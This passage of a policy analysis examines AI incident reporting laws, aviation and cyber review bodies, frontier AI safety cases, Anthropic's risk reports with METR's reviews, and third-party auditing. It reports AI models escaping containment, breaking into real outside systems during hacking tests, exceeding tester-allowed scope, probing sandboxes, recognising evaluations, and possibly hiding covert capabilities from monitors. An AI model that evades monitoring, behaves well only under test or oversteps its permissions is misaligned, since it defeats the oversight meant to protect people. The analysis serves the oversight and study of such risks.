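| Type of incident | Safety, security or violations of rights | Separate channels protect sensitive details but may confuse people about where to report |
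| How far the danger had developed | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | Including near misses brings in far more reports, though too low a threshold buries the useful ones |
| Compulsion | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandates suit severe events; voluntary channels pick up smaller ones |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Protection brings in more reports, but full anonymity makes it hard to ask follow-up questions |
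| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | People may stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of the other choices about its design. Few systems are meant for both, so Wei and Heim think AI may need more than one. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

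In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that required reports only of major harm would capture fewer than 1% of them. The pattern may well be different in AI, but the state laws leave out nearly all near misses by design.

Taking reports from several groups is useful even when one group supplies most of them. One study estimated that American reporting systems captured 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports, but they added details to another 7% from other sources. California lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the state. Hugging Face could have used that channel on 16 July, even though it did not yet know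 which developer was responsible.

The best evidence that mandatory reporting changes companies' behavior comes from data breaches. Where states made companies report breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report them even when thieves had also taken the key. Closing that loophole was associated with a 13.1% fall in complaints. Companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to report breaches, though complaints are only a rough measure of theft.

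Companies also take advantage of vague definitions. When federal rules on reporting car defects were unclear, manufacturers told investigators that the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems. A developer's lawyers could similarly dispute what counts as "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased catastrophic risk."

### NASA's confidential desk and the NTSB

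In US aviation, one body is responsible for learning from mistakes and another for investigating accidents. Both are separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules and punishes violations.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude can report it in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs this system, and since NASA does not regulate airlines, pilots have less reason to fear it. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned. With a few exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report against the pilot. If the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way, it still waives any fine or licence suspension as long as:

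- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days;
- the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

This is just culture turned into a legal rule.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. This shows that crews use it, but doesn't establish that it prevents accidents. Wei and Heim cite research that found it revealed hazards no other source had. Flying has become much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the reporting system.

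The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations, partly to find out what happened, and victims cannot use its conclusions about the cause in a lawsuit for damages.

The NTSB's recommendations can influence legislation. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB made 50 recommendations. A House bill, the ALERT Act, addresses all of them, according to Air Freight News. Two House committees approved it in March 2026, by 62–0 and 53–0, according to ArcaMax.

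The same accident also shows that collecting reports is not enough. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which an airliner and a helicopter near that airport came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The data existed, but officials did not act on the pattern until people had died. According to PolicyRisk, the ALERT Act would make the FAA define these close encounters, track them in a database and report on them every year. An AI agency could just as easily receive hundreds of reports of agents probing their sandboxes and not act on them.

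Aviation's reporting system has also been hard to copy. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good. Wei and Heim see reasons why an AI system might have the same trouble. Developers compete fiercely, already withhold technical information, and have almost no unions like those that helped set up some of aviation's other programmes. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals, but an AI company may worry more about its own liability. An AI version would probably have to protect both the engineer who reports and, within limits, the employer.

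### The short life of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried an NTSB for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board investigated how hackers linked to China broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture, so a board of this kind can find fault with a powerful technology company.

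But the board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It also existed under an executive order rather than a statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. Nobody had revived the board by July 2026, when the Hugging Face breach would have been an obvious case for it to investigate.

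The NTSB, whose duties Congress wrote into law, has lasted nearly sixty years under presidents of both parties. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would create such a body for AI. Prosecutors can demand records, as California is doing in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but they look for violations, and a company under suspicion will say as little as it legally can. In the METR and Redwood review, the researchers had the company's cooperation but had to accept the limits it set. An investigator with subpoena power and no power to punish could have asked why the test continued after 27 June.

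### When silence is cheaper

A company that thinks only about money will report an incident if disclosing it would cost less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of discovery. The table shows the highest disclosure cost at which such a company would still report, assuming the penalty is the maximum fine.

| Rule | Maximum fine | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance of discovery |
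|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, incident hidden for 100 days | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| EU, developer with €10 billion in turnover | €300 million | €30 million | €150 million |

The FRONTIER Act figure uses the maximum fine, which PolicyRisk gives as $1 million per violation per day. A serious incident could easily cost a large developer tens of millions of dollars in delayed launches, lost customers and legal fees, so California's fine is far too small by itself to change the decision whether to report, even if discovery were certain. The daily fine is weakest when an incident is discovered within a few days, and it grows the longer the incident stays hidden. A company that has already hidden an incident for a year may therefore be too frightened to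 admit it.

The simple rule omits that a company caught hiding an incident pays the fine and also suffers the bad publicity and lawsuits it was trying to avoid. This makes immunity more powerful than it first appears. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million, of which $15 million is legal penalties for the incident itself and $5 million is lost business. The chance of discovery is 30%, and the fine for hiding the incident is California's $1 million.

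- **Without immunity**, reporting costs $20 million. Silence costs an average of 30% of $21 million, or $6.3 million, so the company stays silent.
- **With immunity for companies that report**, reporting costs only the $5 million in lost business. Silence still costs $6.3 million on average, so the company reports.

Without immunity, the fine would have to be about $47 million to get the same result. Keeping reports confidential would also help by reducing the loss of business. California already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, as the text on Counsel Stack shows.

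But if immunity covered lawsuits as well as government penalties, victims such as Hugging Face might have to bear their own losses, and developers would have less reason to prevent incidents. Aviation avoids most of this problem by excluding accidents and crimes from immunity. An AI law could do the same by giving immunity for near misses and requiring developers to report actual harm without immunity. Under such a law, OpenAI could have reported the May escape at little legal risk, but would have had to report the July break-in and face the consequences.

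Penalties for failing to report incidents can also discourage a company from looking for them. A developer that does not monitor its agents will find few incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same effect when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that the law does not require the company to do properly. A reporting law therefore works better alongside a minimum standard for monitoring. Whistleblower protections and outside audits also help because they make discovery more likely, and doubling the chance of discovery has roughly the same effect as doubling the fine.

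Fines and immunity matter less to a company that already wants to disclose. OpenAI published far more than any law required, and some of it was embarrassing. The law matters most for developers that would rather not disclose, and the current fines would put little pressure on them.

### Counting what goes unreported

There are no useful official figures on incident reporting yet. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential channel for incident reports but has not published a count. Its first anonymized annual summary is due in 2027. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

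A low number in the first summary could mean that few serious incidents had happened, that companies were hiding them, or that the definition left them out. The third is already partly true, since the state decided that the best-known incident of the year did not count. If California or Congress removed the injury requirement, the change in the number of reports would show how much the old definition had missed.

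Researchers could estimate how many incidents companies hide by comparing two independent lists. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and auditors, staff and victims separately identify 20, ten of which are also on the developer's list. The developer reported half of the incidents that others found, so it probably reported about half of all incidents, which would put the total at around 80. The real number would most likely be higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists. An auditor could check the estimate by examining a random sample of the developer's internal logs.

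Learning is harder to measure than reporting. The most direct test is whether the same kind of incident keeps happening after a company reports it and announces a fix. OpenAI's second escape, in September, is a bad sign, but it is hard to infer a trend from one recurrence, especially when models are becoming more capable and companies are running more of them. Researchers would need the number of escapes per million hours of agent work, before and after each fix and at several developers, and they would need to know whether other companies fixed the same weakness after the first one reported it. If companies kept having incidents that another company had already explained publicly, more reports would do little good until someone was responsible for making companies act on them.

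## Can anyone yet make a sound safety case for a frontier model?

A duty to prove safety is useful only if somebody can meet it. The closest public documents to a real safety case for a frontier model are Anthropic's risk reports. In each, Anthropic breaks a broad claim about risk into narrower claims and gives evidence for them. Unlike a safety case in nuclear power, a risk report mostly covers models already in use, and nobody outside the company has to accept it. Other leading developers seem to have published nothing as close to a safety case. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their company's control. Because METR wrote it, it gives little indication of the case those companies could make for themselves.

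### Anthropic's argument about Mythos 5

The most formal argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that only staff could use, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophe from either is low.

A model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them and make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying its own weights to an outside computer. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and considers how likely each is, how much harm it could do, and whether somebody would stop it in time.

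| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Expected harm if nobody intervenes | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (staff have already seen it) | Certain | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive (it affects the model's behaviour generally) | Very unlikely | No estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent (it appears only in certain situations) | No separate estimate | Low | Likely |

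Pervasive misalignment is the most worrying kind, because Anthropic gives no estimate of the harm and is only fairly hopeful of stopping it. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the words "very unlikely". Anthropic has four arguments for them:

- earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind;
- when staff deliberately trained misaligned models, the bad behaviour was easy to see;
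- the training of these particular models was unlikely to produce it;
- the alignment assessment found no sign of it.

Anthropic itself says the second and third arguments show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

They might, because most of them depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. A model has these if it can deliberately get round the checks its developer uses to assess and restrain it. Months of logs showing no sabotage are good evidence that there was none if the models cannot do this, but if they can, the logs might look clean whether or not sabotage occurred. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Anthropic partly admits it. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that covert capabilities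 are stronger than it believes, that they could change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

Anthropic's case that it could stop a misaligned model has the same weakness. The case relies partly on the model trying more than once, which would give monitoring more chances to catch it. If monitoring catches 30% of attempts, a model that made ten attempts at random would have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of escaping notice every time. But a model that could tell when nobody was watching would act only then, so extra attempts would not make it easier to catch.

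Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic can overlook misbehaviour that its models have not hidden. In July 2026 staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, so a Claude model was checking other Claude models for misconduct. That is probably the only practical way to read so many transcripts, but it works only if the reviewing model is reliable.

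The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's automatic filters that staff had not noticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

### Why METR agreed

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld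 from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They reviewed the report's text fairly lightly, so a deeper review might have changed the verdict in either direction.

The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited is no evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. An argument based on safeguards or good training could still hold for a more capable model, although the developer would have to test whether it does.

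Anthropic has relied on its models' limited capability from the start. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing limited capabilities and experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, so the evidence that these models are well behaved has depended partly on their limited capability.

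Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much anyone should learn from their agreement. For example, suppose such a review would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is not. A reader who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after the review agrees.

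Anthropic's argument about automated research is also getting harder to support. In February 2026 it said there was a very low risk that models would take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. By then its models were doing so well on its tests that the results no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even if all 16 had agreed and been chosen at random, about one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. Staff can also be wrong about how much a model helps them.

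Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research before the August report. In November, after a deeper review with extensive non-public data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again found the risk of catastrophe low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is not much use as a warning if informed people cannot agree whether a model has crossed it.

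### How many clean tests are enough

A developer that relies on testing instead of these arguments about a model's aims and abilities needs many trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is roughly e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim a rate below one in a million with that confidence, they need about three million trials without a failure.

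Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a model that carries out millions of tasks a day. The bound also depends on three assumptions that are hard to satisfy for a frontier model.

One assumption is that the trials are independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and run each 10,000 times, they have three million trials. But if a particular kind of situation triggers the failure, they have effectively tested only 300 cases, and the bound is 3/300, or 1%.

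The trials also have to resemble real use, because the failure rate can vary enormously with the setting. Anthropic's wide search found four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Its first search, which covered only hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, found three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests, or about one in five, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations. These figures aren't fairly comparable, since they cover different models and count slightly different things, but a developer could produce a reassuring number by including enough transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to misbehave.

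The remaining assumption is that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need twice as many clean trials to support the same claim. If the model can hide all its failures, no number of trials can support it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would pass any test it recognised. METR (2026) warned in its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that test awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. That warning became much harder to ignore in December, when UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

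If a sceptical regulator counted only the other 4% as evidence, a thousand clean trials would count as 40, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. The table shows how many trials a developer would need to support a claim of one failure in a million.

| Situation | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| No failures, and testers would notice any | 3 million |
| One failure | 4.7 million |
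| No failures seen, but testers would notice only half | 6 million |
| No failures, but only 4% of trials count | 75 million |
| The model can hide every failure | No number is enough |

Discarding 96% of the evidence may be too harsh, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. It may also voice the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real use. But some of the remaining 4% may also need to be discarded, since a model might suspect a test without saying so in the reasoning that testers read. A developer can therefore no longer assume that its model treats tests as real, and has to present evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour. The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only under test.

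Outsiders mostly learn about such suspicions from the model's written reasoning, and that source may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's post, that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If models stopped revealing their suspicions, the 96% could fall without any improvement in safety.

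### The form of assurance without the method

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the form of a safety case without the work behind it. Those researchers recommend safety cases because aviation, nuclear power and other industries use them, but that is a good reason only if the method carries over along with the name. In those industries, engineers list what could cause harm and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record what remains in a log. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case is mainly an account of this work rather than an argument assembled after the product is finished.

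Feakins and colleagues also find confusion about what counts as a hazard. An influential 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Engineers already treat a system that pursues the wrong goal as hazardous. Feakins and colleagues ask whether such an AI system would count as a hazard only once the damage reached billions, and who would decide. They object to other researchers' suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation matter only for weak models. They think the opposite is more likely, because a company that cannot see inside a powerful model depends more on careful staff.

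Their own worked example has a top goal that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under it are two events that could cause a catastrophe. One is that the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding different aims. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for every step. For weapons, part of the reasoning goes as follows:

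1. The danger comes from weapons-related information in the training data, which is too large to clean completely.
2. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. Somebody with authority decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human ratings, for example, can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

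A reviewer could use this record to see what the developer tried, in what order, and who accepted the result, which is hard to learn from a system card. But the example draws its evidence from separate published studies rather than from one real model, so it shows how to set out a case but not that any model would pass. The example also leaves the measurement problem unsolved. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training like that in step 3 cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even 1% is 10,000 times one in a million, and a model might score well only because it recognised the tests.

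Their treatment of extreme risks is also unconvincing. They acknowledge that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to produce an infinite risk when multiplied by the harm, and they answer with the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. But if the harm is infinite, no precaution is excessive and the rule would forbid the system altogether, so somebody still has to choose a limit. They also concede that setting specific safety requirements is among the hardest problems, because frontier AI has no equivalent of the car industry's ISO 26262 standard to derive them from.

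Anthropic's August report addresses some of this criticism, since it covers training and internal use and lists specific ways harm could occur. But it came out a month after the date it covers, and staff were already using the models, so it could have little effect on their design.

### Safety cases or candid risk reports

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether safety cases deserve priority. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies could make convincing ones if very powerful AI arrived within about four years, or that they would voluntarily slow down if they couldn't. He would rather have them publish risk reports that collect evidence of danger as readily as evidence of safety. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, although he helped to create the AI version of the safety case. He thinks safety cases take more work and restrict development more, which makes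 it harder to pass laws requiring them. But he values them as a way of thinking, because trying to write one made him take seriously the problems that are too rare to appear in tests but still occur in use.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's objection applies only to bad safety cases, because a good one also consists of evidence about risk collected throughout development. That is true of the method as they describe it, but developers who use it still have an incentive to argue for safety. The Nimrod team had the same incentive, and it worked in an industry that knew the method well.

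Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this debate is premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing particular hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the same methods, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which investigators were good. But some of the most useful evidence, such as how a model gets past monitoring, may also be the most dangerous to publish.

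Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the August report for its openness but complains that Anthropic concedes objections without changing its conclusions. A risk report leaves a company free to do this, but a safety case would not, at least where the regulator could refuse it.

Whether to require a safety case or a risk report therefore depends largely on whether a regulator can block a model when the argument for its safety fails. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company if the regulator has that power. When the company can release the model regardless, requiring a safety case mostly encourages it to sound confident, and a candid risk report is more useful. American regulators still mostly lack the power to block a release. Legislators could require risk reports now and give an agency that power later.

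### Which arguments hold today

Developers can make some parts of a safety case well, but each part has a point at which it stops working.

| Argument | Standing at the end of 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill to help with a given harm | Sound for weaker models and narrow harms, if skilled testers tried hard to draw the skill out | A model with the skill, as Mythos already has for hacking |
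| The model could not sabotage its developer undetected | A reasonable best guess, but not proof | Better planning, or reliable recognition of tests and monitoring |
| Safeguards would stop misuse | Partly sound while the model stays on the developer's servers | A new way round the safeguards, an unnoticed gap in them, or publication of the weights |
| The model has no dangerous aims | Unproven | It needs methods that can reliably find hidden aims |

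A sound safety case is therefore possible for a weak model in a narrow use, but probably not yet for the most capable models when their developers use them freely in-house. The best available argument for those models is that they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but developers are working hard to make them more capable, which would undermine that argument.

Blind trials could show whether the methods are improving. One team would train a set of models, some with hidden aims that they are also trained to conceal. A second team, not told which models these were, would assess the whole set in the usual way. If it found 20 hidden aims out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but the result would be far better evidence than anyone has now. Anthropic already trains misaligned models on purpose, so it has much of what it would need. Some doubt would remain, because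 aims that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

Developers could also state in each risk report what would prove its claims wrong. For example, Anthropic could say it would withdraw its claim about covert capabilities if a model disabled a monitor and staff took more than a week to notice. Since Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, readers would have a useful record within two or three years. The strongest sign of progress would be an outside review that concluded the risk would stay low even if the model could evade its tests, because the safeguards would still work.

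## Can outside reviewers be both independent and well informed?

To judge a frontier developer's safety, an outside reviewer needs training records, logs of internal agents and the passages the developer redacts from its published reports. American reviewers mostly have no legal right to this material, so they have to ask the developer, which can refuse, set conditions or choose a more lenient reviewer next time. A reviewer who doesn't ask for special access avoids that pressure, but has to work from system cards and ordinary use of the model, and will miss whatever the developer left out. Unless this conflict is resolved, compulsory audits may add little to what developers already publish.

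The conflict gets worse when the developer also pays the reviewer. Economists have measured this effect, though in factories rather than AI companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

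Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
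2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

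The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrank the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear, since the regulator usually reserved closure warnings and power cuts for plants far above the limit.

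Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could influence who audited whom.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI auditors will face the same conflict of interest, since each company in the White House accord will choose its own auditor. Leniency would probably be subtler than in Gujarat, where auditors apparently made up numbers. An AI auditor might ask for fewer documents, or accept a vague answer about why some agents ran without monitoring.

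Back-checks would work for only some parts of an AI review. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Similarly, a second team could repeat a hacking test or reread a sample of an AI company's logs. It would be much harder to check the first team's opinion that a safety framework is strict enough, because two honest experts could disagree.

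Back-checks also deter less when each auditor has few clients. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it faked a reading at every one, and each faked reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would get checked was about 96%. For an AI auditor that faked results for both of its two clients, the chance would be only 36%. A regulator would therefore have to recheck nearly every AI audit, though with so few developers it could probably do so.

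Random assignment needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms could assess a frontier developer, and conflicts of interest ruled out one that had just worked for that developer and another that had just worked for its main rival, only one firm would remain and the assignment could not be random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, as it surely is in AI.

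More fundamentally, the Gujarat experiment was about auditors' honesty, and they already knew how to measure pollution. An honest AI auditor could still fail to notice that a model was hiding an ability. The Gujarat regulator also had real power. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. More honest reports would probably change AI developers' behaviour less if no one could act on them.

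### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, deals with the information problem by letting manufacturers' own employees do part of its certification work, as it has for more than fifty years. These employees, whom it called authorised representatives when Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, know the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so a country can delegate a great deal and still have a very good safety record.

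Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

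- The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.
- In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which contributed to the crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it.
- In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
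- FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsh, but these findings also rest on evidence from other sources. The count of delegated tasks comes from the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the survey was Boeing's own.

Boeing's representatives were well informed but not independent. The FAA's engineers did not depend on Boeing for their pay, but managers who gave Boeing's interests too much weight still overruled some of them. Public funding therefore does not guarantee independence. A rule requiring Boeing's representatives to report serious concerns directly to the FAA might have helped more than another layer of review, if someone at the FAA had been willing to act on them.

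The FAA has since taken back some of this work and returned part of it. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX* (2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternate weeks from September 2025. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found comparable results, and the FAA restored Boeing's authority in July 2026.

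This is a useful way to test whether a company can check itself, but it is weak evidence about the problem behind the crashes. Boeing knew about the comparison, and the certificates cover individual aircraft as they leave the factory, whereas the flaw in MCAS was in its design. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas in the design of the newest variant, the MAX-7. An AI regulator could similarly leave routine tests to the developer, check a sample of the results against its own, and examine new safeguards and dangerous abilities itself.

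### How outsiders review frontier developers now

Most of what the public knows from inside frontier developers comes from METR and two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI.

| | METR | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors; METR does not charge developers for its reviews | British taxpayers | American taxpayers |
| Basis for access | Each developer's consent | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation |
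| Time allowed | About three weeks to a month for several exercises in 2026 | Varies | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under the June 2026 order |
| Who controls publication | METR writes the findings; developers can keep confidential material out | AISI, within what it has agreed with the developer | The government |

Outside reviewers' access usually depends on a contract written for that review. Brundage and colleagues find that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of a review. Readers of a favourable review therefore often cannot tell what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

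METR discloses more than this. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version received on 3 March, then published both reviews with an appendix on its process and how they differed. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, so it did not rely entirely on Anthropic's evidence. However, when METR published, Anthropic had not yet updated the public report, so readers could not see the wording that the second review assessed. METR promised a further review if the final text changed its opinion.

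In May, METR (2026) again published both the original and updated versions of a review, this time one that criticised Anthropic's argument about automated research. Anthropic still cooperated with the deeper review in November. A reviewer that depends on consent can therefore criticise a developer and keep its access, at least when the developer is unusually open and the criticism does not delay a launch. Outsiders do not know what would happen if the criticism did delay one.

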